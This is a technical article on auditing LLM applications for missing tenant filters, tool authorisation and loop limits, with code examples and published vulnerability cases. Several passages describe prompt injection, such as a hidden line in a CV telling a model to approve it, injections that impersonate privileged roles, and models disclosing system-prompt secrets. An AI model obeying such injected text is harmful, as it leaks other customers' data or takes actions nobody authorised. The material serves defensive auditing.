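# Auditing the code of LLM applications for missing tenant isolation, tool authorisation, and step and spend limits

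## What is audited, and what counts as a missing control?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Companies turn these models into products by surrounding them with ordinary software that logs users in, looks up documents, sends text to the model and acts on its output. Auditors read this surrounding software. They can't read the model itself in the same way because it consists of billions of learned numbers.

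Developers of LLM applications often leave out three controls. The first is tenant isolation, a filter that keeps one customer's documents out of another customer's answers. The second is tool authorisation, which checks on whose authority an action is being taken and whether that person is allowed to take it. The third is a limit on how many steps a single request can take and how much money it can spend.

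The first control, tenant isolation, matters because most business software serves many customers from one installation. A *tenant* is a customer organisation whose data must stay separate from that of the others. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) note that the cost of giving each tenant its own document store, model endpoint and set of tools grows with the number of tenants rather than with actual use. Tenants therefore tend to share these resources, and only code keeps one company's documents separate from another's.

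### One request through a retrieval application

Suppose two retailers, Acme and Birch, are tenants of the same support assistant, and a clerk at Acme asks it how long customers have to return a bicycle.

The application first checks a password or token, then attaches to the request a record of the *caller*, the authenticated person or service on whose behalf the request runs, together with the caller's tenant. Authentication establishes who the caller is, while authorisation determines what that caller may see or do. People often confuse the two, so *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorisation in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, discourages the abbreviation "auth", which could mean either.

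The application then runs a search. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), it fetches stored text that matches the question and adds it to the model's prompt, so that the model can base its answer on the company's own documents. The text usually sits in a *vector store*, a database that holds passages as lists of numbers and returns the entries closest to the query, which roughly means the closest in meaning. Birch's returns policy is also close to a question about returns, so only a *tenant filter*, a condition that limits the search to the calling tenant's documents, keeps it out of the results.

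The application then builds the prompt from the retrieved passages, the clerk's question and a *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The model writes an answer, and the application shows it to the clerk. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak any text it receives, and conclude that the application must isolate tenants' data before it builds the prompt.

### One request through an agent

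The retrieval application makes one pass and produces text. An *agent* is a program in which a model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses again, repeatedly. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives weather lookups, account details and refunds for lost orders as examples. A *tool call* is a function name and arguments that the model produces and software then executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic's servers execute calls to a few tools, such as web search, but the product's own code executes calls to most tools, and an auditor can read that code.

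Say the clerk now types that order 1182 never arrived and asks for a refund. On the first turn the model's output is a call to the search tool. The application runs the search, appends the passages to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. On the second turn the output is a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount, and the application contacts the payment company. On the third turn the output is plain text confirming the refund, and the loop ends. Arceo and Narsing write such a run as

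i₁, φ₁, r₁, i₂, φ₂, r₂, …, iₙ, ∅, rₙ

where each i is a step of model computation, each φ a tool call, each r a response, and ∅ the absence of a call. The run stops at the first step whose output contains no tool call. Unless the application adds a limit of its own, then, model output determines how long the run lasts. Every turn also sends the earlier conversation again, so the input to each paid call is longer than the last.

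The search in this run was a tool call, like the refund, but its authorisation is easy to overlook. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as tool invocations, and holds that both need authorisation.

Many tools now sit outside the product's own code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications with external systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The request path is the same under MCP. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the model never connects directly to a data source and the host application mediates every exchange, which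 makes the host the natural place to enforce a policy.

### Model output is a proposal

A model's output depends on all the text in its prompt, some of which may come from strangers. *Prompt injection* is text that reaches the model as data and changes what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. Database software can keep instructions separate from data, but a model processes its prompt as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words). David C therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

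All three controls rest on the rule that ordinary code must decide what data the application reads, what action runs and when the run stops. Anyone whose text reaches the prompt can help to shape the model's output, so the application must treat that output as a proposal, not as authorisation.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states the part about actions formally. The model proposes an action *a* and its parameters, choosing from a finite list of action types. A function σ(*a*, parameters, context) then returns allow or deny, where the context includes the caller's identity and the scope of the session. If σ is deterministic, sits outside the model and checks every action before it runs, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that σ denies. This is close to true by definition, and it covers only which actions run, not whether the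 model behaves sensibly within what σ allows. But it replaces a question about the model with three about the code: whether σ exists, whether every path to the action passes through it, and whether it encodes the right policy. An auditor can answer the first two by reading the code, and can at least make progress on the third.

The application can still use what the model has read. An agent that could not act on an order number it found in a document would be of little use. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes information that fills in the details of an action the user is already authorised to take from information that would expand the user's authority. For example, if an Acme clerk may refund Acme's orders, the agent may take the number of an Acme order from a retrieved email. If the email supplies the number of a Birch order instead, the application should refuse the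 refund, however persuasive the email is.

A system prompt instruction such as "Only use this customer's data" does not restrict retrieval, because the search has already run and Birch's passages are in the prompt by the time the model processes it. Those passages may not be labelled as Birch's, and even a perfectly obedient model could not follow the instruction if it could not tell whose they were.

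Models also do not always follow their instructions. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, placed a random secret in the system prompt of 363 models, with an instruction to protect it, and 296 of them disclosed it. A single disclosure was enough to count, so the figure measures how many models can fail, not how often each one does. In the measurements reported in *aiAuthZ* (2026), one model refused an attack that another carried out, and the most expensive model was not the safest.

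Training can lower the failure rate. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains models to reason about permissions as they generate text, and reports more correct refusals of unauthorised requests, high accuracy on permitted tasks and good results against automated attacks. Such training seems worth having as a second layer, but a model that refused 99.9% of improper requests would still let through about 100 of every 100,000, and an attacker can keep trying. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) accordingly states in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that authorisation checks "must not be delegated to the LLM", through the system prompt or otherwise.

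### The assistant that Acme and Birch share

The Python program below is a small version of the support assistant. Its loop follows the pattern in OpenAI's guide, and comments mark the three defects.

```python
import json, os
from openai import OpenAI
from helpdesk import login_required, payments, store

llm = OpenAI()
PAYMENT_KEY = os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"]
SYSTEM = "You are the support assistant of {t}. Only use {t}'s data."

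def search_documents(query):
    return store.search(query, top_k=5)    # DEFECT 1: no tenant filter

def issue_refund(order_id, amount):        # DEFECT 2: shared key, no check
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, PAYMENT_KEY)

def schema(name, **args):
    return {"type": "function", "name": name, "parameters": {
        "type": "object", "additionalProperties": False,
        "required": list(args),
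        "properties": {a: {"type": t} for a, t in args.items()}}}

FUNCTIONS = {"search_documents": search_documents,
             "issue_refund": issue_refund}
TOOLS = [schema("search_documents", query="string"),
         schema("issue_refund", order_id="string", amount="number")]

@login_required
def answer(caller, question):
    items = [{"role": "user", "content": question}]
    while True:                            # DEFECT 3: no step or spend limit
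        reply = llm.responses.create(
            model="gpt-6-astra", tools=TOOLS, input=items,
            instructions=SYSTEM.format(t=caller.tenant))
        items += reply.output
        calls = [i for i in reply.output if i.type == "function_call"]
        if not calls:
            return reply.output_text
        for call in calls:
            result = FUNCTIONS[call.name](**json.loads(call.arguments))
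            items.append({"type": "function_call_output",
                          "call_id": call.call_id,
                          "output": json.dumps(result)})
```

The three names from `helpdesk` belong to the application. `login_required` rejects anyone without a valid session and passes in the caller, whose `tenant` is Acme or Birch. `store.search` searches one collection that holds both companies' documents. `payments.refund` refunds any order the key covers, which includes both companies' orders. Neither `store.search` nor `payments.refund` adds a check, and nothing outside `answer` stops a run early.

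In the first defect, the search receives only the query, so the caller's tenant has no effect on the results. In the second, the program refunds whatever order and amount the model's output contains, using a key with far more authority than any one clerk has. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*. The tool's schema can require `order_id` to be a string, but it can't restrict whose order the string identifies. In the third, the loop ends only when the model's output contains no tool call.

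After login, the program uses `caller` only once, to write the company's name into the system prompt. `caller` is available on every request, so the program could have used it to protect Birch's documents.

### Wrong lines and absent lines

Most well-known security bugs are unsafe operations, lines that an auditor can point to. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares one with a missing control, using two functions from the same invoicing application, both behind the same login check. The first function pastes text from the user's request into a database query, which lets the user rewrite the query. That line would be faulty in any application. The second function fetches an invoice by its number and returns it. The code is well formed, but it doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the caller's account, so any logged-in user can read any invoice by supplying its number.

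The second function would be correct as written in an application where invoices were shared documents. Duarte and colleagues therefore describe a missing check as "a claim about the whole application, not about a line". Likewise, `store.search(query, top_k=5)` is a defect because the collection holds two companies' documents and no other code narrows the search, and an auditor has to look beyond that line to establish both facts. Finding a check nearby is not enough either, because it may compare the wrong things.

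MITRE attributes missing authorisation to omission at the design stage, and mentions programs that began with a single user and later moved to many. The assistant could easily have such a history. While Acme was the only customer, the search was correct and the payment key reached only Acme's orders. When Birch signed up, both functions began to expose one company to the other, though the code had not changed.

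The loop in the example is also missing a control, because it has no second exit to stop it while the model's output still contains tool calls. The `while True` line is not itself the fault, since a `while` loop is the standard structure for an agent. Anthropic's guide describes a loop that repeats for as long as the model's output contains tool calls, and that description does not include a count of turns.

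Ordinary tests pass on code that lacks these controls, because they mostly check expected behaviour. They might check that the answer to a question about Acme's returns policy contains the policy, that refunding a real order moves the money, and that a typical question gets a reply after two or three turns. To expose a missing control, a test would need a second tenant's documents in the store, an order that the caller has no right to refund, or a stand-in model that never stops producing tool calls. A developer who overlooked a control probably didn't think to test for it either.

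## How does a search return another tenant's documents?

The assistant's `store.search` receives nothing that identifies the caller, so a clerk at Acme and a clerk at Birch who ask the same question get the same five passages.

The ranking also does not depend on who the caller is. An *embedding model* converts the stored passages and the question into vectors, and the store scores each passage only by how close its vector is to the question's. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorisation gap. They find the same gap in keyword search, which ranks passages by matching words, and in hybrid search, which combines the two methods.

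Their condition for secure retrieval has two halves. For a user u, a query q and a shared collection D, the search may return only the documents in

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where θ is a minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. For tenant isolation, P can be very simple: permit if the document's owner is the user's tenant, and otherwise deny. The relevance function doesn't take the user as an input, so a better embedding model can't do the work of P.

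Suppose an Acme clerk asks how much notice the company must give to end its courier contract. Both retailers use couriers, and their contracts look much alike. With invented scores, the closest passages might be these:

| Passage | Owner | Relevance | P for an Acme clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier contract, notice clause | Birch | 0.91 | deny |
| Courier contract, notice clause | Acme | 0.88 | permit |
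| Letter ending an earlier courier contract | Birch | 0.84 | deny |
| List of courier contacts | Acme | 0.77 | permit |
| Checklist for changing suppliers | Acme | 0.71 | permit |
| Bicycle returns policy | Acme | 0.32 | permit |

An unfiltered search for the top three returns Birch's contract, Acme's contract and Birch's letter. Birch's contract might come first because it uses the clerk's words, "notice" and "end", while Acme's uses "termination". The model may then tell the clerk that the notice period is Birch's 30 days when Acme's is 90. This answer is wrong and reveals a term of Birch's contract. If θ is 0.6 and the search applies both halves of the condition, the top three are Acme's contract, its contact list and its checklist. The search excludes Acme's returns policy because it is not relevant enough.

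### How often an unfiltered search leaks

In May 2026, Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat published measurements of this kind of leak. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and gave each 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in topics. They then ran four configurations of OGX, the open-source framework in which they had implemented their own design. The agent's loop ran on either the client or the server, and the search ran with or without an access policy.

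Each configuration received 300 permitted queries and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's query for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. No probes leaked with the policy, wherever the loop ran, compared with 98 to 100% without it. Where the loop runs still matters for security, because a tampered client can skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one. Acme and Birch's assistant runs its loop on the server.

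Arceo and Narsing also sent each configuration 90 prompt injections designed to override instructions, impersonate a privileged role, invoke a debugging mode or manipulate the context. Without the policy, 72 of the 90 retrieved another tenant's data when the loop ran on the client, and 56 did when it ran on the server. The leaks came through ordinary relevance ranking, so the attackers' wording probably contributed little. With the policy, none of the 90 succeeded, because the policy compares the user's attributes with the document's, and a prompt's wording doesn't change either set of attributes.

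The leakage rate of nearly 100% shows how reliably a curious user can get at another tenant's data. It doesn't estimate how often a routine question leaks, because the probes asked for another tenant's documents and the unfiltered search returned the closest text, as it does for any question. A separate benchmark by Arceo and Narsing comes a little closer to that estimate. It used vectors generated so that different tenants' documents were about 0.95 similar, and unfiltered retrieval leaked on 52% of queries. Filtering also raised the share of relevant passages among the top five from 0.200 to 0.433, and a relevant passage always ranked first.

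Arceo and Narsing state that their result of zero leaks assumes the login service maps each token to the right tenant, every document carries an owner label that never changes, and the vector store applies filters correctly. If these assumptions hold, zero leakage follows from the design, and the experiment mainly confirms that OGX implements it. The data are synthetic, and Arceo and Narsing tested their own system. The assumptions are still a useful checklist for an auditor, because real products have broken at least two of them.

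The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search, of which roughly 14 went to contacting the authentication server, under 1 to evaluating the policy and about 5 to looking up the tenant's store. A call to a commercial model in the same tests took 3 to 7 seconds. An application that has already verified the caller's session, as the assistant has, may avoid most of the 14 milliseconds.

### Filtering during the search and after it

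An application can apply the tenant condition while it searches, or it can search everything and then discard what the caller isn't allowed to see. Discarding afterwards doesn't leak if the code is correct, but it can lose documents that the caller needed. In the courier example, the top three results of an unfiltered search are two Birch passages and one Acme passage. After the application removes the Birch passages, the clerk gets only one result, even though the store contains two other relevant Acme passages.

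Filtering results after the search loses a larger share of the correct passages as the collection grows. Arceo and Narsing tested a search that fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then filtered them. They measured recall, the share of the correct passages that the search returned. Recall was 1.000 with 100 passages in the store, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000.

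Suppose a tenant owns 1% of the passages, and ownership is unrelated to how closely a passage matches the query. If the application fetches 25 candidates and then filters them by tenant, an average of 0.25 passages remain, and about 78% of searches return nothing. The application would have to fetch 500 candidates to expect five usable passages. A developer who sees the assistant fail to find obvious documents may well suspect the filter and remove it.

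Filtering after the search also brings other tenants' text into the application's memory, where one faulty line of code can release it. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated such faults in application code and found leaks in 2 of 1,000 queries. They found none when the database applied the tenant condition as part of the query. The leak rate depends on the faults they chose to simulate, so it is weak evidence of how often real code fails. Their timings are more informative. On 50,000 documents with 20 tenants, a search with tenant and category conditions took a median of 0.46 milliseconds as one database query and 1.77 milliseconds when the application merged results from two tables.

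Filtering during the search also has weaknesses. Many vector stores speed up searches with a graph that links each passage to similar ones, and a search follows these links towards the passages closest to the query. If the search may visit only one tenant's passages, and that tenant owns very few, most links lead to passages it can't visit. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) warns that a search can then fail because the remaining graph is sparse or disconnected.

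*RACORN* (2026) reports that two existing methods of this kind never reached a recall of 0.9 when 1% of items or fewer passed the filter. At 0.1%, which is each tenant's share if 1,000 tenants are equally large, their recall stayed below 0.03. The paper's own method, RACORN-1, stayed above 0.95. But at 0.1%, the fastest approach on every dataset was simply to compare the query with each item that passed the filter. It was 6 to 238 times faster than RACORN-1 at a recall of 0.9. That timing assumes the system already has the list of passing items. An index on the owner label supplies this list, so the approach suits tenant filters well.

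Arceo and Narsing recommend stores that apply filters natively, and name pgvector (an extension to the PostgreSQL database), Qdrant and Milvus. However, Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, found that PostgreSQL with pgvector often chose an approximate index scan when an exact scan would have found every match in comparable time. Milvus kept its recall steadier, partly by switching to an exact comparison when few items passed the filter. An auditor who sees the tenant condition in the query can conclude that it excludes other tenants' passages, but the search may still miss some of the caller's own. The auditor can check this quickly by searching for a known document that belongs to the smallest tenant.

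### The repaired search

The assistant's search needs one more condition and one more argument. Assume that `store.search` accepts a `where` condition and applies it during the search.

```python
from functools import partial

def search_documents(caller, query):
    return store.search(query, top_k=5,
                        where={"tenant": caller.tenant})

# In answer(), before the loop:
    functions = {**FUNCTIONS,
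                 "search_documents": partial(search_documents, caller)}

# In the loop, replacing the call through FUNCTIONS:
            result = functions[call.name](**json.loads(call.arguments))
```

`login_required` supplies `caller` from the verified session, and `partial` fixes it as the function's first argument before the model produces any output. The tool's schema still has `query` as its only argument. If it also had a `tenant` argument, the model's output would determine whose documents were searched, and anyone who injected text into the prompt could change that choice. The new signature also makes old code that calls `search_documents(query)` fail with an error instead of searching everyone's documents.

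In PostgreSQL with pgvector, the same search looks like this, and the application fills in `tenant` from the session:

```sql
SELECT content
FROM documents
WHERE tenant_id = %(tenant)s
ORDER BY embedding <=> %(query_vector)s
LIMIT 5;
```

The operator `<=>` computes the distance between two vectors. A developer writes the `WHERE` line in a query of this form and can leave it out. Unless the database itself enforces isolation, Budigi and Sirigiri therefore go too far when they call such a query correct by construction and argue that no application-layer filter can be forgotten.

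Developers sometimes leave this condition out. LobeChat is an open-source chat application that lets users upload and search files. In versions up to 2.2.9, its `semanticSearch` method had no condition on the user's identifier, according to *CVE-2026-59098* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw.) Any logged-in user who supplied the identifier of someone else's file or knowledge base could retrieve its text. This flaw exposed one user to another rather than one company to another, as do most of the published cases below, but the missing condition has the same form.

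### Other paths to the same documents

The repair covers one function, but applications usually access their stored text in several ways. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation and concluded that leakage can begin at many points in the pipeline.

A single function can check access on some code paths and not on others. In Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat application, the function `get_sources_from_items` turns a user's references to files and knowledge bases into searches. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44560* (2026) records that two of its five code paths checked access and three did not. The application checked the user's right to a file when it loaded the whole file, but not when it searched the file for relevant passages, which was the default. Version 0.9.0 fixed these paths. OSV's *CVE-2026-45398* (2026), an entry in an open-source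 vulnerability database, reported another gap in versions before 0.9.5. The access check for the retrieval interface covered collections whose names began with `user-memory-` or `file-`, but skipped knowledge bases, whose names are bare identifiers.

The table shows what to look for on each path, in the style of the assistant's own code. `mine` stands for `{"tenant": caller.tenant}`.

| Path | Condition absent | Condition present |
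|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | `keywords.search(query)` | `keywords.search(query, where=mine)` |
| Fetch by identifier | `store.get(doc_id)` | `store.get(doc_id, where=mine)` |
| Ingestion | `store.add(text)` | `store.add(text, tenant=caller.tenant)` |
| Deletion | `store.delete(doc_id)` | `store.delete(doc_id, where=mine)` |
| Answer cache | `cache.get(question)` | `cache.get((caller.tenant, question))` |
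| Conversation memory | `memory.load(session_id)` | `memory.load(session_id, where={**mine, "user": caller.id})` |

**Keyword search.** Applications often run a keyword search beside the vector search and merge the results (hybrid search), because embeddings handle order numbers and product codes poorly. Both searches need the tenant filter, and the store has to apply it in both. In a forum thread for the vector database Weaviate, *Hybrid Search Date Filter Ignored When No Matching Data in Range?*, a user of version 1.30.0 describes a hybrid search restricted to two weeks in May. The collection held nothing from those weeks, but the search returned documents from March. A member of staff attributed this to a known problem with keyword search and filters, and the release notes for Weaviate's *v1.30.1* list a fix for filters that match no documents. A tenant filter also matches nothing when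 a new customer has yet to upload a document, so the same fault could have returned other customers' documents in that customer's first search, even though the application code looked correct.

Developers may not think to filter a fetch by identifier, because they tend to see it as a lookup rather than a search. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a live memory service in which each tenant has fleets of agents and a memory can belong to one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant. The service identified the calling agent and passed that identity along, but the code that fetched a memory by its identifier checked only the tenant. An agent could therefore read memories reserved for other agents in the same tenant. The operator fixed this during the study. Margalit and colleagues conclude that a service must check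 the full access condition on every retrieval path.

**Ingestion.** Even a correct filter can return another tenant's documents if their owner label is missing or wrong. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that extracted facts from users' conversations and stored each fact as a new record. The extraction step didn't pass on the user's name, so the owner label defaulted to an empty string, which the system treated as shared with everyone. If Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at three o'clock, every other user's search could return that fact. The developers noticed the bug before any outside user was exposed, and fixed it with one line that copied the owner from the original record to the new one. An application also needs to copy the owner to summaries, translations and any other text it derives from a document.

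An application can also attach the wrong owner to a document when a user asks it to. Before version 0.9.5, Open WebUI let users add a file to their own knowledge base by giving its identifier, without checking who owned it. Checkmarx's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* notes that the file's contents then became available through the ordinary search. That search could return another user's file even if it filtered correctly by knowledge base.

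A delete query without a tenant condition lets one customer destroy another's documents. NVD's *CVE-2026-23522 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a LobeChat query for removing files from a knowledge base in which someone had commented out the condition on the user's identifier. Any logged-in user could then remove other people's files by giving the identifiers of the file and the knowledge base. These identifiers are random and hard to guess, but according to the entry they can leak through shared links and logs. Updates carry the same risk. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58580* (2026) lists five LobeChat methods that changed records by message identifier alone, while neighbouring methods also required the user's identifier. Such a difference between neighbouring functions is one of the easier signs for an auditor to spot.

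**Answer caches.** To save money, an application may store answers and reuse them. A *semantic cache* compares the new question's vector with the vectors of earlier questions and returns a stored answer if the similarity reaches a set level. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, report that providers often share such caches across tenants, because more users mean more reuse. Suppose an Acme clerk asks how long customers have to return a bicycle, and a Birch clerk asks the same question an hour later. If the cache key contains only the question, the Birch clerk gets Acme's policy. The application checks the cache before it searches, so the repaired `search_documents` never runs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) reports that the root cause of such disclosures is a cache key that omits the tenant or session.

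Adding the tenant to the cache key fixes this if everyone at the tenant may see the same documents. If permissions differ within the tenant, the key must also include the user. Either change means fewer reused answers, a drawback that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Gaire and colleagues suggest turning off cache sharing between users altogether.

**Conversation memory.** Many assistants store past conversations and retrieve parts of them later, but a session identifier does not reliably identify a conversation's owner. In Langflow, a tool for building LLM applications, the memory component selected messages by `session_id` without checking whose session it was. Two users with the same session identifier could read each other's history, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9130* (2026). The flaw affected only installations with several users and automatic login switched off. In Cheshire Cat AI,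 a framework for building assistants, one endpoint did not filter stored messages by user. OSV's *CVE-2026-85093* (2026) reports that anyone with permission to read memory could page through every user's messages.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which a shared memory store returned one user's entries to another. Giving each user a separate store, filtering searches by owner, and checking who owned the results each blocked the leak.

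Shared memory can also do harm without exposing any secret. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that serve several people from one memory. In their example, one user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, applies it to a request from a colleague who meant the calendar year, and returns a wrong count of patients with no sign of the error. Across three datasets, one user's harmless remark changed the output in 57 to 71% of later users' runs. Yang and colleagues wrote the remarks themselves and paired them with related tasks that the agent, built on the older model GPT-4o, otherwise got right. The rates therefore show how easily the effect occurs rather than how common it is. A tenant filter would keep Birch's conventions out of Acme's answers, but colleagues at Acme would still affect one another's answers unless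 the memory also recorded whose convention each one was.

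## Why can a tenant filter be present and still fail?

A search call that includes `where={"tenant": t}` may still fail to isolate tenants. The value of `t` may come from the wrong place, the code may omit the condition on some requests, or another part of the query may cancel it.

### A tenant that the requester chooses

```python
# Tenant from the request body: wrong
store.search(body["query"], where={"tenant": body["tenant"]})

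# Tenant from the model's output: wrong
def search_documents(query, tenant):
    return store.search(query, where={"tenant": tenant})

# Tenant from the verified session: right
store.search(query, where={"tenant": caller.tenant})
```

The first version usually passes testing because the product's web page fills in the right tenant. But a Birch clerk can send the same request without the web page, put "acme" in the body and receive Acme's documents. In the second version, the model's output sets the tenant, so anyone whose text reaches the prompt can influence it.

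*CVE-2026-22730 SQL Injection in Spring AI's MariaDB Vector Store* (SecureLayer7, 2026) describes an assistant that a financial services company was two weeks from launching. HR analysts were supposed to retrieve only documents labelled HR, but the code copied the department into the filter from a web request parameter. SecureLayer7 focuses on injecting SQL through the filter, but the application had no second check, so an analyst could apparently have retrieved Finance documents just by changing the parameter to Finance.

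Some applications deliberately let a model write search filters. In LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, `SelfQueryRetriever` uses a model to turn the question into a structured query, which a translator converts into search parameters. This helps with questions such as "Which contracts did we sign after March?" The model can safely choose a date or a category if ordinary code adds the tenant filter afterwards and the model can't filter on the tenant field.

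A request may also have to name a tenant when one person works for several. A bookkeeper who serves both Acme and Birch has to pick one of them. The application can accept that choice after checking it against the session:

```python
if body["tenant"] not in caller.tenants:
    raise PermissionError("caller does not belong to this tenant")
```

### A condition that drops out

```python
where = {"tenant": caller.tenant} if caller.tenant else None
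store.search(query, where=where)
```

A developer might apply the filter only when a request has a tenant, so that a nightly job, which has no caller, can search everything. But any other request without a tenant, perhaps because a new login method doesn't supply one, can also search everything. The code should refuse to search without a tenant, and the nightly job should use a separate function that ordinary requests can't reach.

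When a filter is missing, libraries often search every document. Spring AI is a framework for building AI applications in Java. According to Spring's *Retrieval Augmented Generation* guide, its question-answering component searches all documents unless the developer supplies a filter. Its class for pgvector, `PgVectorStore`, adds a filter to the query only if the filter's text isn't empty. In the agent framework Agno, the gap is at upload. Agno's *Per-User Isolation* example explains that everyone can retrieve a document that was uploaded without a user identifier. Agno documents this as intended behaviour, but it also happens when a developer forgets to pass the identifier.

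Weaviate rejects requests that arrive without a tenant if the collection has multi-tenancy switched on. In a forum thread titled *BUG*, a user included the tenant in a request to delete a reference, but the server rejected it as "without tenant". Some fault had apparently dropped the tenant on the way, but no other tenant's data was exposed.

Another filter can also replace the tenant condition:

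```python
where = {"tenant": caller.tenant, **filters}    # filters can replace the tenant
where = {**filters, "tenant": caller.tenant}    # the session's tenant always wins
```

When two entries have the same key, Python keeps the later value. If `filters` comes from the request, the first line lets the requester choose the tenant.

Spring AI has a broader form of this problem. Spring's guide shows a document retriever whose filter correctly takes the tenant from the server's own context. But a developer can also attach a filter to an individual request, and the guide states that this one "takes precedence" over the retriever's. If a developer sets the tenant on the retriever and later adds a category menu that uses request filters, each search with a category loses the tenant condition unless the developer repeats it in the request filter.

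### An OR that admits other tenants

```sql
WHERE tenant_id = %(tenant)s AND category = 'returns' OR category = 'delivery'
```

SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so this condition matches the caller's documents about returns and every tenant's documents about delivery. Putting parentheses around the two category checks fixes this, as does using `category IN ('returns', 'delivery')`. A test that selects a single category would pass, because the code adds the `OR` only when there is more than one category.

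Sometimes a developer adds an `OR` deliberately, as in `tenant_id = %(tenant)s OR shared`, which lets every tenant read common help pages. The `shared` column then controls access, so the auditor has to find all the code that can set it. If a Birch clerk can set it by ticking a box marked "share", Acme can read that row too, though the clerk probably meant to share it only with colleagues.

### Filters pasted together from strings

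```python
# Pasted: an apostrophe in category changes the query
f"WHERE tenant_id = '{caller.tenant}' AND category = '{category}'"

# Bound: the database driver keeps the values separate from the query's logic
"WHERE tenant_id = %(tenant)s AND category = %(category)s"
```

In the pasted version, the apostrophe in the category "Children's bikes" ends the quoted text, and the database parses the rest as part of the query. This causes an error for an honest user, but an attacker can write a category in which the text after the apostrophe is valid logic that cancels the tenant condition. The tenant comes from the session and is correct, so an auditor who checks only the tenant's source would approve this code.

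In 2026, researchers repeatedly found this kind of flaw in Spring AI's filter converters. A developer using Spring AI builds a filter from a *key* (the name of a field, such as `tenant`), an operator and a value, rather than by pasting strings. A converter class inside the framework then turns the filter into text in the database's query language.

Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI's `AbstractFilterExpressionConverter`, the base class for its other filter converters. The method `doSingleValue()` put double quotes around text values but didn't escape double quotes inside them. The PostgreSQL and Oracle converters inherited this method. A logged-in user who controlled a filter value could therefore alter the condition and read other people's documents. The flaw affected applications that relied on these filters for tenant isolation, role-based access or document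 restrictions. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) points out that developers who followed Spring AI's documentation exactly were vulnerable, because nothing about the filter builder suggested that they had to check values first.

Spring's developers made `doSingleValue()` abstract, so every converter must now implement it. They also added a helper, `emitJsonValue()`, which escapes values with a standard JSON library. The same change fixed the MariaDB converter, which had put single quotes around values without escaping single quotes inside them. SecureLayer7 suggests that reviewers missed the MariaDB flaw because the query looked safe at a glance, with proper placeholders for the vector and the distance limit. But a placeholder can stand only for a value, not a whole condition, so the framework had pasted the filter directly into the query.

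Two weeks later, the security company Tenable reported that PostgreSQL users were still exposed. Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026) explains that `emitJsonValue()` leaves single quotes alone, because they have no special meaning in JSON. But `PgVectorStore` places the filter inside a single-quoted SQL string. An ordinary category shows the problem:

```text
The value:        Children's bikes
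Escaped as JSON:  "Children's bikes"                    correct
Placed in SQL:    '$.category == "Children's bikes"'    ends after "Children"
```

The March repair had escaped the value for the inner language but not for the outer one. Tenable also found that `doKey()`, the method that writes the key, escaped nothing. `OracleVectorStore` and `CouchbaseSearchVectorStore` followed the same pattern. An attacker could delete documents as well as read them. Tenable quotes a filter-based delete operation for the PostgreSQL store from the project's main branch, although SecureLayer7 had stated that the store had none.

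Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) followed on 27 April, matching Tenable's publication date and fixed versions. It covers unescaped keys and values in several converters, and states that only applications that pass user-supplied input as a filter are affected. An application that filters only by the session's tenant is therefore safe, unless customers can choose their own tenant identifiers. Adding a user-supplied category to that filter makes the application vulnerable.

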